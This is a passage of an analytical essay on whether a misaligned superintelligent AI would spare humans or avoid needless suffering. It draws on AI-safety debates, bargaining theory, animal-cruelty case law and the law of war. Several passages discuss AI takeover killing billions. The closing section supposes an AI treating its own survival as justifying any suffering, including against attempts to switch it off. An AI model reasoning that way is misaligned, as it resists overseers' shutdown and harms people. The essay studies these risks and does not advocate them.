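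Christiano, in a comment on the post, guesses that killing humans would increase the AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion, and that keeping the Earth habitable might slow it down by about a month. These gains are so small that even a tiny preference about humans, in either direction, would outweigh them. He thinks tiny preferences are common. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people would spend much more than that on treating fictional characters well, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

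Soares had already said in the post that making an AI care about humans even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it good values. Replying to Christiano, he calls it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans, but adds that it might then replace people with an improved imitation, which he would still count as killing them. In the comments on another of Soares's posts, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Christiano says that by kindness he means some respect for what existing weak creatures want, and that humans have a little of it. Yudkowsky had listed about ten accidents that made humans kind, such as our ancestors' need to trade favours, and thought machines were very unlikely to have anything similar. Christiano finds this unconvincing because a long list of separate causes suggests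 that other minds would have some causes of kindness of their own.

Soares doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He says he might pay five dollars to give all fish what they want, but not if the same five dollars could satisfy them in a way that eventually taught them the meaning of friendship. His example shows that an agent can reject an option that uses hardly any resources if it likes a similar one slightly more.

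*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, extends the argument by suggesting that people who want to preserve nature would probably edit it if they could, perhaps by giving anaesthetic to animals that larvae eat alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might edit them too, or it might decide that nearly all life forms count equally as people and build a paradise for nematode worms. These examples show a danger to humans more than a failure to prevent suffering, since the anaesthetic would spare the animals pain and the paradise would be an improvement for the worms.

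Christiano is probably right that very small preferences would determine whether an AI spared humans if sparing them took as few resources as he thinks. But neither he nor Soares can show which preferences training will produce, and Christiano still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent.

But an agent could spare humans and still cause a great deal of suffering, for example by leaving the Earth alone and using workers in pain everywhere else. Humans need only one planet, so the resources needed to spare them stay roughly the same as the agent expands, whereas its workers and simulations may multiply with everything it does. Suppose an agent would devote only a trillionth of its output to preventing suffering. In the factory example, preventing all the suffering takes a ten-thousandth of output, which is a hundred million times as much. The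 agent's trillionth would prevent 0.009 units of suffering out of 900,000.

Conversely, an agent that cared only about suffering might spare its workers pain but kill every human painlessly. Carlsmith describes a broader kind of niceness that might protect both groups. A nice agent gives some weight to what others want because they want it, and helps them on their own terms when this requires only a small sacrifice. Workers in pain presumably want the pain to stop, so a nice agent would have a reason to stop it. How much it would do still depends on what it considers a small sacrifice.

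Another commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* asks why an AI with a trillionth part of kindness couldn't also have a trillionth part of pleasure in its enemies' suffering. Christiano accepts that an AI might have preferences about humans that conflict with our own, though he sees little in AI training that would reward spite. In the formula, a taste for suffering would make w negative. Methods A and B yield the same amount of product, so an agent with even a slight taste for suffering would choose A, which causes 100,000 more units of it. A tiny weight decides the choice only when the options are otherwise nearly equal, and in those cases it can do harm as easily as good.

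### Bargains

An agent that doesn't care about suffering at all might still prevent it if someone paid. Suppose the factory's owner gives suffering no weight, while a neighbour gives it a weight of one in a million. The owner would lose 0.01 units of product by switching from B to C, and the neighbour values the switch at 0.9 units. Any payment between those amounts leaves both better off.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse discuss such deals in their Forethought essay *Convergence and Compromise*. If Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, Bob can agree to recycle and Annie can agree to stop littering, and both will think the world has improved. Even if most people care little about the welfare of digital minds, a minority who do care could pay for better treatment if it was cheap. Superintelligent assistants could find many more of these deals than people do now, and might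 make contracts that nobody could break.

MacAskill and Moorhouse are less hopeful about agents that value every extra unit of resources equally. Two such agents may each want to use everything for something very specific, so that no compromise gives either much more than it could get with its own share. In one of their examples, two people agree that worship matters most but want to worship different gods, and nobody can worship both at once.

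Preventing suffering seems easier to reconcile with other goals than creating happiness. A paperclip maker and an agent that wanted to fill space with happy people would compete for the same steel. But an agent that only wanted to prevent suffering would not object to a universe full of paperclips, as long as nobody suffered in making them. If all the factories used C, the paperclip maker would get 99.99 per cent of what it wanted, and there would be no suffering for the other agent to object to.

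Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues that agents with different values may each expect to do better by compromising than by competing for everything. Suppose the paperclip maker has a 90 per cent chance of winning a struggle for the factory. If it wins, it will use B, and if its opponent wins, the factory will close. On average, the struggle would yield 90 units for the paperclip maker and 810,000 units of suffering. If they agree instead that the paperclip maker may make 95 units painlessly, both do better, even before counting the resources lost in the struggle.

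The opponent could get this agreement because it had some chance of winning. MacAskill and Moorhouse stress that the result of any bargain depends on each side's power and on what happens if they don't agree. In the factory example, buying out all the suffering would take a ten-thousandth of the paperclip maker's output, however large that output becomes. People who owned less than that could buy relief for only some of the victims. The victims themselves might own nothing, especially if they were simulations inside the agent's own computers. If only a few people or machines held power, perhaps none of them would care enough to pay.

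A much stronger agent may not need to bargain, because offering it a payment doesn't help if it can just take the payment. Soares argues that an AI would stop trading with humans once it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner.

Paying to prevent suffering may also invite threats. If the owner learned that a neighbour would pay up to 0.9 units to stop it using B, it might build painful factories just to be paid to close them. In an honest deal, the owner would have used B even without a buyer, but the buyer may find that hard to check. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that if bad things weigh more heavily than good ones, even a small share of resources spent on carrying out threats could destroy most of the value of the future. They have no ready solution, and doubt whether everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats.

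Agents that each care too little to act alone might do better by cooperating. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a million people who each own a galaxy and value copies of themselves a thousand times as much as some good that everybody shares, such as flourishing civilisations. Acting alone, each would make copies. If they all agreed to produce the shared good instead, each would get a million times as much of something worth a thousandth as much, and so would be a thousand times better off.

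The same reasoning applies to factories. Suppose several owners each give suffering a weight of one in a billion, less than a tenth of what it would take for one of them to give up B alone. If twelve of them agree to switch to C, each loses 0.01 units of product, and together they prevent 10.8 million units of suffering. Each owner values that reduction at 0.0108, so all twelve gain even though each cares very little about suffering. With a million owners, each would gain far more.

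Each owner would do better still if it kept using B while the other eleven switched. Forethought thinks this problem is surprisingly hard to solve with voluntary contracts, even for superintelligent agents. An agent might, for example, modify itself to stop valuing the shared good, so that it had no reason to contribute. Governments usually solve the problem by taxing everyone, so Forethought favours spreading power widely while letting a government tax people for shared goods they vote for.

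A single agent in control of everything couldn't make this agreement, because there would be no other owners to switch with it. Forethought suggests a possible exception if the universe contains many agents that reason in similar ways. One of them might treat its own choice as evidence of what the others will choose. If it switched to C, many distant factories would probably have switched too, so it could count the suffering at all of them in its decision. Soares says this kind of reasoning has seemed like "mumbojumbo" to him whenever he has looked at it closely. A paperclip maker that agreed with him, and whose weight was below the threshold, would keep using B.

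## What laws against unnecessary suffering have achieved

Farm animals cannot pay humans to stop hurting them or threaten those who refuse, so they get only the protection humans choose to give them. Animal cruelty laws are therefore probably the best evidence of what a principle against unnecessary suffering achieves when the stronger party decides which purposes can justify suffering. Governments have written a very similar principle into the law of war, but there the people who suffer have their own armies.

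### Five questions for an English court

Britain's animal protection statutes were the first in the world. Fordyce (2017), in *Suffering in Non-Human Animals*, traces how their wording changed. The Act of 1822 punished cruelty, the Act of 1911 added the phrase "unnecessary suffering", and the Animal Welfare Act 2006, which covers England and Wales, dropped the word "cruelly". Under section 4 of the 2006 Act, a prosecutor must prove that an animal suffered before the court considers whether the suffering was unnecessary.

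Fordyce treats the first question as scientific and the second as ethical. Even the first can be difficult to answer. Researchers who reviewed 42 expert reports submitted to English courts found many disputes about what suffering is and how to assess it.

Section 4(3) lists five things to consider when answering the second question. Could the person reasonably have avoided or reduced the suffering? Did the conduct comply with any relevant legislation, licence or official code of practice? Did it have a legitimate purpose, such as benefiting the animal or protecting a person, property or another animal? Was the suffering proportionate to that purpose? Would a reasonably competent and humane person have behaved this way?

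A court that took all five seriously would apply something close to Bilchitz's test, which is much stricter than the waste-only reading. Zouma, the footballer who kicked his cat, would fail on nearly every point.

But the Act does not apply these questions to some of the most common ways of hurting animals. Other sections specify which mutilations are lawful and when, deal separately with regulated biomedical research, and exempt fishing. A farmer who has followed an official code can also cite that in his defence, and officials write these codes to suit existing farming practices.

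Laws against unnecessary suffering have little to do with killing. In Patchett v Macdougall, a man had shot a dog dead. The court called this reprehensible but acquitted him because there was no direct evidence that the dog had suffered.

### What the courts stopped

In the English case Ford v Wiley (1889), a farmer had sawn the horns off his cattle. Hornless cattle were easier to keep together in a yard and fetched a slightly better price, so the pain served a purpose, but the judges ruled against him. In passages that Bilchitz quotes, they required "proportion between the object and the means" and said that a court must always consider the pain's intensity and duration as well as its purpose.

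The ruling did more than forbid waste. The court expected the farmer to forgo the extra convenience and money, even though he could not get them without removing the horns. In terms of the earlier formula, the judges gave suffering some weight of its own instead of using it only to break ties.

Waters v Braithwaite (1913) concerned farmers who brought cows to market unmilked. A full udder showed buyers that a cow was a good milker, but it was very painful for the cow. The court refused to accept the practice just because it was usual. It said that if this was the custom, "it is time that it should cease", and that people would have to find another way to judge a cow. Nobody lost anything very important, since the sellers could still sell their cows and the buyers could still inspect them.

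South Africa modelled its animal protection laws on the British ones. In S v Edmunds (1968), a man shot a dachshund with his son's pellet gun after it crawled under a wire fence that enclosed some ducks. He was trying to protect the ducks, which was a good purpose, but the court upheld his conviction because, with a little more trouble, he could have chased the dog away, or hit it lightly and then spoken to the neighbours.

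The boldest decision Bilchitz describes is the Israeli Supreme Court's in the Noah case, which concerned force-feeding geese to produce foie gras. The majority asked whether the purpose was socially valuable, how the means were connected with it, and whether the harm was proportionate. They found that foie gras was a luxury, that force-feeding severely harmed the geese, and that neither profit nor the farmers' existing livelihoods could justify it. They declared the regulations governing the industry invalid, which opened the way to a ban.

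Some people lost their living as a result, so this was a real sacrifice. But most Israelis would hardly have noticed it, because few people eat foie gras often. Applying the same three questions to cheap chicken would have affected nearly everyone's dinner.

### What the courts accepted

Rex v Moato (1947) began with two dogs fighting in a South African street. The owner of one hit the other with a metal stick and left a wound eight inches long and an inch deep. A magistrate convicted him, but a higher court overturned the conviction.

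Judge Van den Heever set out a test that looks quite demanding. A person who causes suffering must have a reasonable purpose, and someone with a lawful purpose can still break the law by choosing an unreasonable method. It would be an offence to hit a horse over the head with a pick-axe handle, or to beat one with an ordinary riding crop until it fainted or died.

He then considered what this test might mean for farmers, who castrated cattle without pain relief and branded them on the hide when they could have branded the horns or hooves. If suffering were unnecessary whenever a gentler method existed, prosecutors could charge farmers all over the country. He concluded that a court should instead ask whether the method was reasonable by the "normal moral perceptions" of the average civilised person of the day. Farmers could carry on as before under that standard.

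On this point the law required even less than the waste-only reading does. If a brand on the horn identifies a cow as well as a brand on the hide, and takes no more work, then the pain of branding the hide is pure waste. The judge thought Parliament could not have meant to change farming so much, though he did not find that the horn brand was worse for the farmer. Bilchitz objects that the judge never properly applied his own test to castration and branding.

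English courts have reasoned in a similar way about farming. They have held that the law does not require people to cause the least suffering possible, as long as they carry out an activity in a reasonable way, and they have judged what is reasonable partly by what legislation allows. A prosecution of a veal producer who kept calves in narrow crates failed on this reasoning. The practice later ended in Britain because the government banned the crates by regulation from 1990, not because a court ruled that they caused "unnecessary suffering".

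A judge who leaves reform to the legislature may still care a good deal about animals. A court hears one case at a time, with evidence from two parties, and may not be the right body to redesign an industry. If Van den Heever had ruled that castration required anaesthetic, thousands of farmers would immediately have become criminals under an Act that nobody had thought applied to them.

But waiting for the legislature leaves the decision with the people who benefit from the practice. Humans now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens. Laws that protect a dog from being shot with a pellet gun have existed throughout the growth of factory farming, which has mostly been legal in the countries that have such laws.

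### Weapons that cause more suffering than they need to

Both sides in a war intend to injure people, so a rule against all suffering would be useless. In the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, the first treaty to limit suffering in war, governments agreed not to use explosive bullets weighing less than 400 grammes. They reasoned that the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces, that disabling soldiers is enough to achieve this, and that weapons which "uselessly aggravate" the suffering of disabled men exceed that aim.

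Greenwood, in *The Law of Weaponry at the Start of the New Millennium*, explains why governments banned exploding bullets but not high-explosive shells. An ordinary rifle bullet could already disable a man, so a bullet that exploded inside him only made the wound worse. High-explosive shells were just as deadly, but one shell could disable several men or destroy a building.

So far, this forbids only waste. But Greenwood points out that the governments also refused to count two real advantages. They expressly refused to let anyone justify a weapon that made death inevitable on the grounds that a dead soldier cannot recover and fight again. By implication, they also rejected the advantage that a savage weapon may terrify the enemy. An army that cared only about winning would want both, so the Declaration did restrict which purposes could make suffering necessary.

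Later treaties turned the reasoning into a general rule. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbade weapons "calculated to cause unnecessary suffering", and the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions forbids weapons and methods of war "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". The International Committee of the Red Cross regards the rule as binding on all states. According to its *Rule 70. Weapons of a Nature to Cause Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering*, states generally agree that suffering with no military purpose breaks the rule, and many say that suffering out of proportion to the military advantage does too.

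Applying the rule is harder because the two sides of the comparison have so little in common. On the military side, Greenwood includes a weapon's price, how easily an army can supply it, and how well it protects the soldiers who use it. He thinks troops have a valid reason to choose a crueller weapon if using a gentler one would significantly increase their own casualties.

Civilians have stronger protection under the rule of proportionality, which Greenwood considers a more substantial constraint than the rule that protects soldiers from unnecessary suffering. Commanders must call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, even when they cannot get that advantage in any other way. They may also have to accept more risk to their own troops. The rule shows that states can agree to a law that requires them to give up something they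 want.

He describes the effects of the soldiers' rule as "very limited". He found almost no weapon introduced in the twentieth century that experts generally agreed was illegal under it. A 1973 United Nations survey gave examples of prohibited weapons, such as barbed lances and projectiles filled with glass, but no modern army was keen to use them.

This may understate the rule's effect, since a weapon that a government abandoned because of the rule would never have entered service. Additional Protocol I requires states to check whether each new weapon would be legal. But the ICRC's *Review of new weapons* reports that only a few countries are known to have set up formal procedures for this, so governments have probably abandoned few weapons this way.

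The rule has had more influence as a reason to ban particular weapons by treaty. The ICRC says it originally motivated the 1925 ban on using poison gas, inspired the 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind soldiers, and was part of the basis for the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines. These bans might have been harder to negotiate without a shared principle to appeal to.

Those who tried to ban weapons sometimes had motives besides concern for the victims. Greenwood notes that the twelfth-century attempts to ban the crossbow were made partly because it let common foot soldiers kill mounted knights. Britain later proposed banning submarines, which threatened the supremacy of its surface fleet.

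States may also change their minds when a banned weapon starts to look useful. The ICRC has warned that recent reversals on landmines and cluster munitions could weaken treaties that have saved countless lives. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty. Mines still maim people as they did when the treaty was adopted in 1997, but these governments now valued their usefulness more.

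### The nuclear weapons opinion

In December 1994, the United Nations General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The court's answer, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), contains the best-known definition of unnecessary suffering in the law of war: "a harm greater than that unavoidable to achieve legitimate military objectives".

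In the definition, "unavoidable" means necessary for a particular end, and "legitimate" limits which ends count. An army that wanted to exterminate a people could not defend the deaths as unavoidable, because its purpose is not legitimate. Destroying an enemy's weapons or cutting its supply lines is legitimate, but the definition by itself does not specify how much suffering such an objective can justify.

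The *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Higgins* (1996) argues that the rule against unnecessary suffering requires a balance between necessity and humanity, and does not prohibit even vast suffering in itself. In her view, this explains why states could ban dum-dum bullets, which expand inside the body, while the legality of flamethrowers and napalm remained disputed. Napalm causes far more suffering than dum-dum bullets, but armies had more use for it.

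The judges found that using nuclear weapons seemed "scarcely reconcilable" with the law of war and would generally break it. They considered the suffering of soldiers, the harm to civilians and the danger of radiation. But they said they could not decide whether a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons in extreme self-defence, when its "very survival" was at stake. They split seven to seven on this part of the opinion, and the President's casting vote carried it.

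The seven judges who voted against it did not all do so for the same reason. The *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Weeramantry* maintained that any use of nuclear weapons would be illegal. It objected to the word "generally" because it might let a state act as "the sole judge in its own cause". Higgins thought the court should have worked through the law instead of declining to answer. She was also troubled that its formula left open the possibility that a state fighting for survival could lawfully break the law of war. Even the nuclear powers had not asked for that, and had accepted that any lawful use would have to comply with the law of war.

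The ICJ said that nuclear weapons would generally be illegal, but that it could not tell whether a state could lawfully use them as a last resort to ensure its survival, the purpose that states value most. This left the question open and did not amount to approval. Higgins thought that only defence against untold suffering, or against the obliteration of a state or people, could conceivably justify the suffering that nuclear weapons normally cause. Many people would agree with her, but a government that believed it was facing obliteration would probably not wait for a court to confirm the danger.

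### The attempt to define the ban medically

Doctors made the best-developed attempt to take military purposes out of the definition. Robin Coupland, who worked for the ICRC, led a group of experts in the SIrUS project, named after "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". In *Towards a Determination of Which Weapons Cause "Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering"* (1998), Coupland proposes that lawyers should consider what a weapon does to the human body before considering its technology.

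Coupland's group used ICRC records of 26,636 war-wounded people admitted to hospital, together with military publications, to work out the usual effects of ordinary weapons such as rifles, shells and grenades. Among 8,295 patients with wounds from bullets or fragments, fewer than 10 per cent had a first wound in the Red Cross's grade 3, the category for the largest wounds. About 4 to 5 per cent of people with bullet or fragment wounds died in hospital. The group proposed that a weapon causes unnecessary suffering if its design foreseeably produces any of four effects that go beyond this baseline.

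| Effect | Weapons that Coupland says produce it |
|---|---|
| A specific disease, abnormal physical or mental state, permanent disability or disfigurement | Chemical and biological weapons, blinding lasers, mines set off by a footstep |
| Death of more than 25 per cent of victims in the field, or more than 5 per cent in hospital | Exploding bullets, burning weapons, mines set off by a footstep |
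| Grade 3 wounds | Exploding bullets, dum-dum bullets, mines set off by a footstep |
| Harm with no well-recognised and proven treatment | Blinding lasers |

Coupland adds that nuclear weapons would meet every criterion except the one about large wounds, though he leaves the nuclear debate to others.

The criteria apply only to effects that follow from a weapon's design. A sniper who aims at people's heads will kill more of them, but that is due to how the sniper uses the rifle. A mine that explodes under a foot will take off the foot or leg no matter who laid the mine, so the criteria apply to the amputation.

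Unlike the ICJ's definition, these criteria can be applied without knowing what anyone hopes to achieve. The verdict on blinding lasers is the same whether or not a general wants to blind the enemy. Defenders of these lasers said that blinding a soldier was better than killing him. Coupland replies that ordinary weapons don't always kill, and that the argument ignores how disabling sudden blindness is.

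Military purposes still influenced the project, because its baseline consisted of weapons that armies already used. An ordinary rifle could therefore hardly fail the test, however much suffering rifles cause. Coupland's group judged new weapons by the wounds that armies already inflicted, much as Van den Heever had judged farmers by what civilised people of his time accepted. This was probably sensible, because no government would have considered a test that outlawed its rifles. Coupland says the project would fail if people rejected the criteria because they fell short of total disarmament.

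The other way was an exception for weapons that destroy tanks and ships. These weapons kill many of the crew when they hit, so they appear to break the limit on deaths. Coupland says this limit cannot be used here "because of the military need to use such weapons". By making that exception, the group accepted that a purpose could outweigh a medical criterion.

Governments wanted military need to count throughout. *ICRC Expert Meeting on Legal Reviews of Weapons and the SIrUS Project* (Daoust, 2001) reports that government experts met at Jongny-sur-Vevey in Switzerland in January 2001 to discuss the project, with the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France among the states represented. *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36 of Additional Protocol I* (McClelland, 2003) reports that some of them criticised the way the Red Cross classified wounds, but that a legal objection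 caused the most unease. The objection was that nobody can say whether an injury is superfluous without knowing what was militarily necessary, so the medical criteria supplied "only half the equation".

Greenwood makes the same objection. He points out that people find a weapon especially horrible if soldiers cannot take cover from it, but this also makes the weapon effective because it disables more of them. He values the medical data for making the comparison less anecdotal, but he does not think meeting one of the criteria is enough to make a weapon illegal.

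The objection is right about the meaning of "unnecessary", because Coupland's criteria leave out what the injury is for. But the criteria could have served as a rule that forbids certain injuries whatever they achieve. Governments accepted roughly such a rule when they banned blinding lasers, perhaps because their armies did not yet depend on the weapon.

States did not adopt the four criteria as the legal test. The World Medical Association adopted a resolution on the project in 1998 and rescinded it in 2008. The project still helped by drawing attention to the duty to check new weapons and to the value of medical evidence in doing so, according to McClelland, who reviewed weapons for the British Army. In 2006 the ICRC published a guide to help states with these reviews. A reviewer who follows the law as governments understand it will look at the wounds a weapon causes and then ask what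 the army needs.

### How far this record applies to other agents

These laws have done more than stop suffering that served no purpose. The farmer in Ford v Wiley lost some money, Israel's goose farmers lost much more, and the governments at St Petersburg gave up a way of making sure that wounded men never fought again. Humans evidently give some weight to the suffering of animals and enemies, but usually too little to override a purpose that most people in the society care about. Where concern for suffering has prevailed, people could generally keep their main purpose and change the method, or only a few people had much to lose.

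An agent with alien goals might do worse than this because it lacked human sympathy. Van den Heever thought the sole purpose of South Africa's Act was to stop people from offending their fellow citizens' finer feelings by acting cruelly. Other judges and scholars have severely criticised this view, and Judge Cameron has held that such statutes protect animals because animals can suffer. Even if Van den Heever was wrong about the law's purpose, he was probably right that such feelings help explain why people pass and enforce it. A paperclip maker would not have these feelings, or fellow citizens who had them.

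A paperclip maker that accepted the principle might also do better than humans in some respects, because it would lack their habits. Farmers branded hides out of habit, but the paperclip maker would have to brand the horn instead if that worked equally well. If it could recognise pain and was sincere about avoiding it, it would not need a prosecutor to catch it or expert witnesses to argue about whether a cow was in pain. Much illegal cruelty among humans goes undiscovered. An agent that reliably followed even the waste-only reading could eliminate some suffering that human courts have tolerated.

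A paperclip maker doesn't eat veal or own shares in a chicken company, so it might judge those industries more fairly than a human court would, but it would have its own interest in paperclips. The man who shot the dachshund came before judges who had no stake in his ducks. Judges were far more lenient about castration and branding, which were used to produce food for their whole society, probably including themselves. An agent that controlled everything would always be judging practices that benefited it.

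The law of war may be an even less reliable guide, because it depends partly on fear. A government that bans exploding bullets protects its own soldiers as well as the enemy's, provided the enemy keeps the agreement. The five states that gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty were preparing to face an enemy that had never joined it. Fear of retaliation gives nobody a reason to be kind to chickens, and it would give an agent far stronger than humans little reason to be kind to humans.

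The question that the ICJ left open might also cover more cases for such an agent than for a state. An agent can usually do more towards its goals, whatever they are, if it continues to exist. If it treated its own survival as a reason that could justify any suffering, it might apply that reason to every serious attempt to switch it off. That reason would not cover ordinary production, since losing a few paperclips does not threaten its existence. To justify suffering there, it would need to rely on the value it places on paperclips, much as farmers have relied on the value people place on cheap meat.

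Human purposes have at least changed over time, as they did with fur coats. British ministers also banned veal crates, which a court had allowed. Campaigners could appeal to people who already cared a little about animals and had many other things to wear and eat, but no campaign would make a paperclip maker want fewer paperclips.
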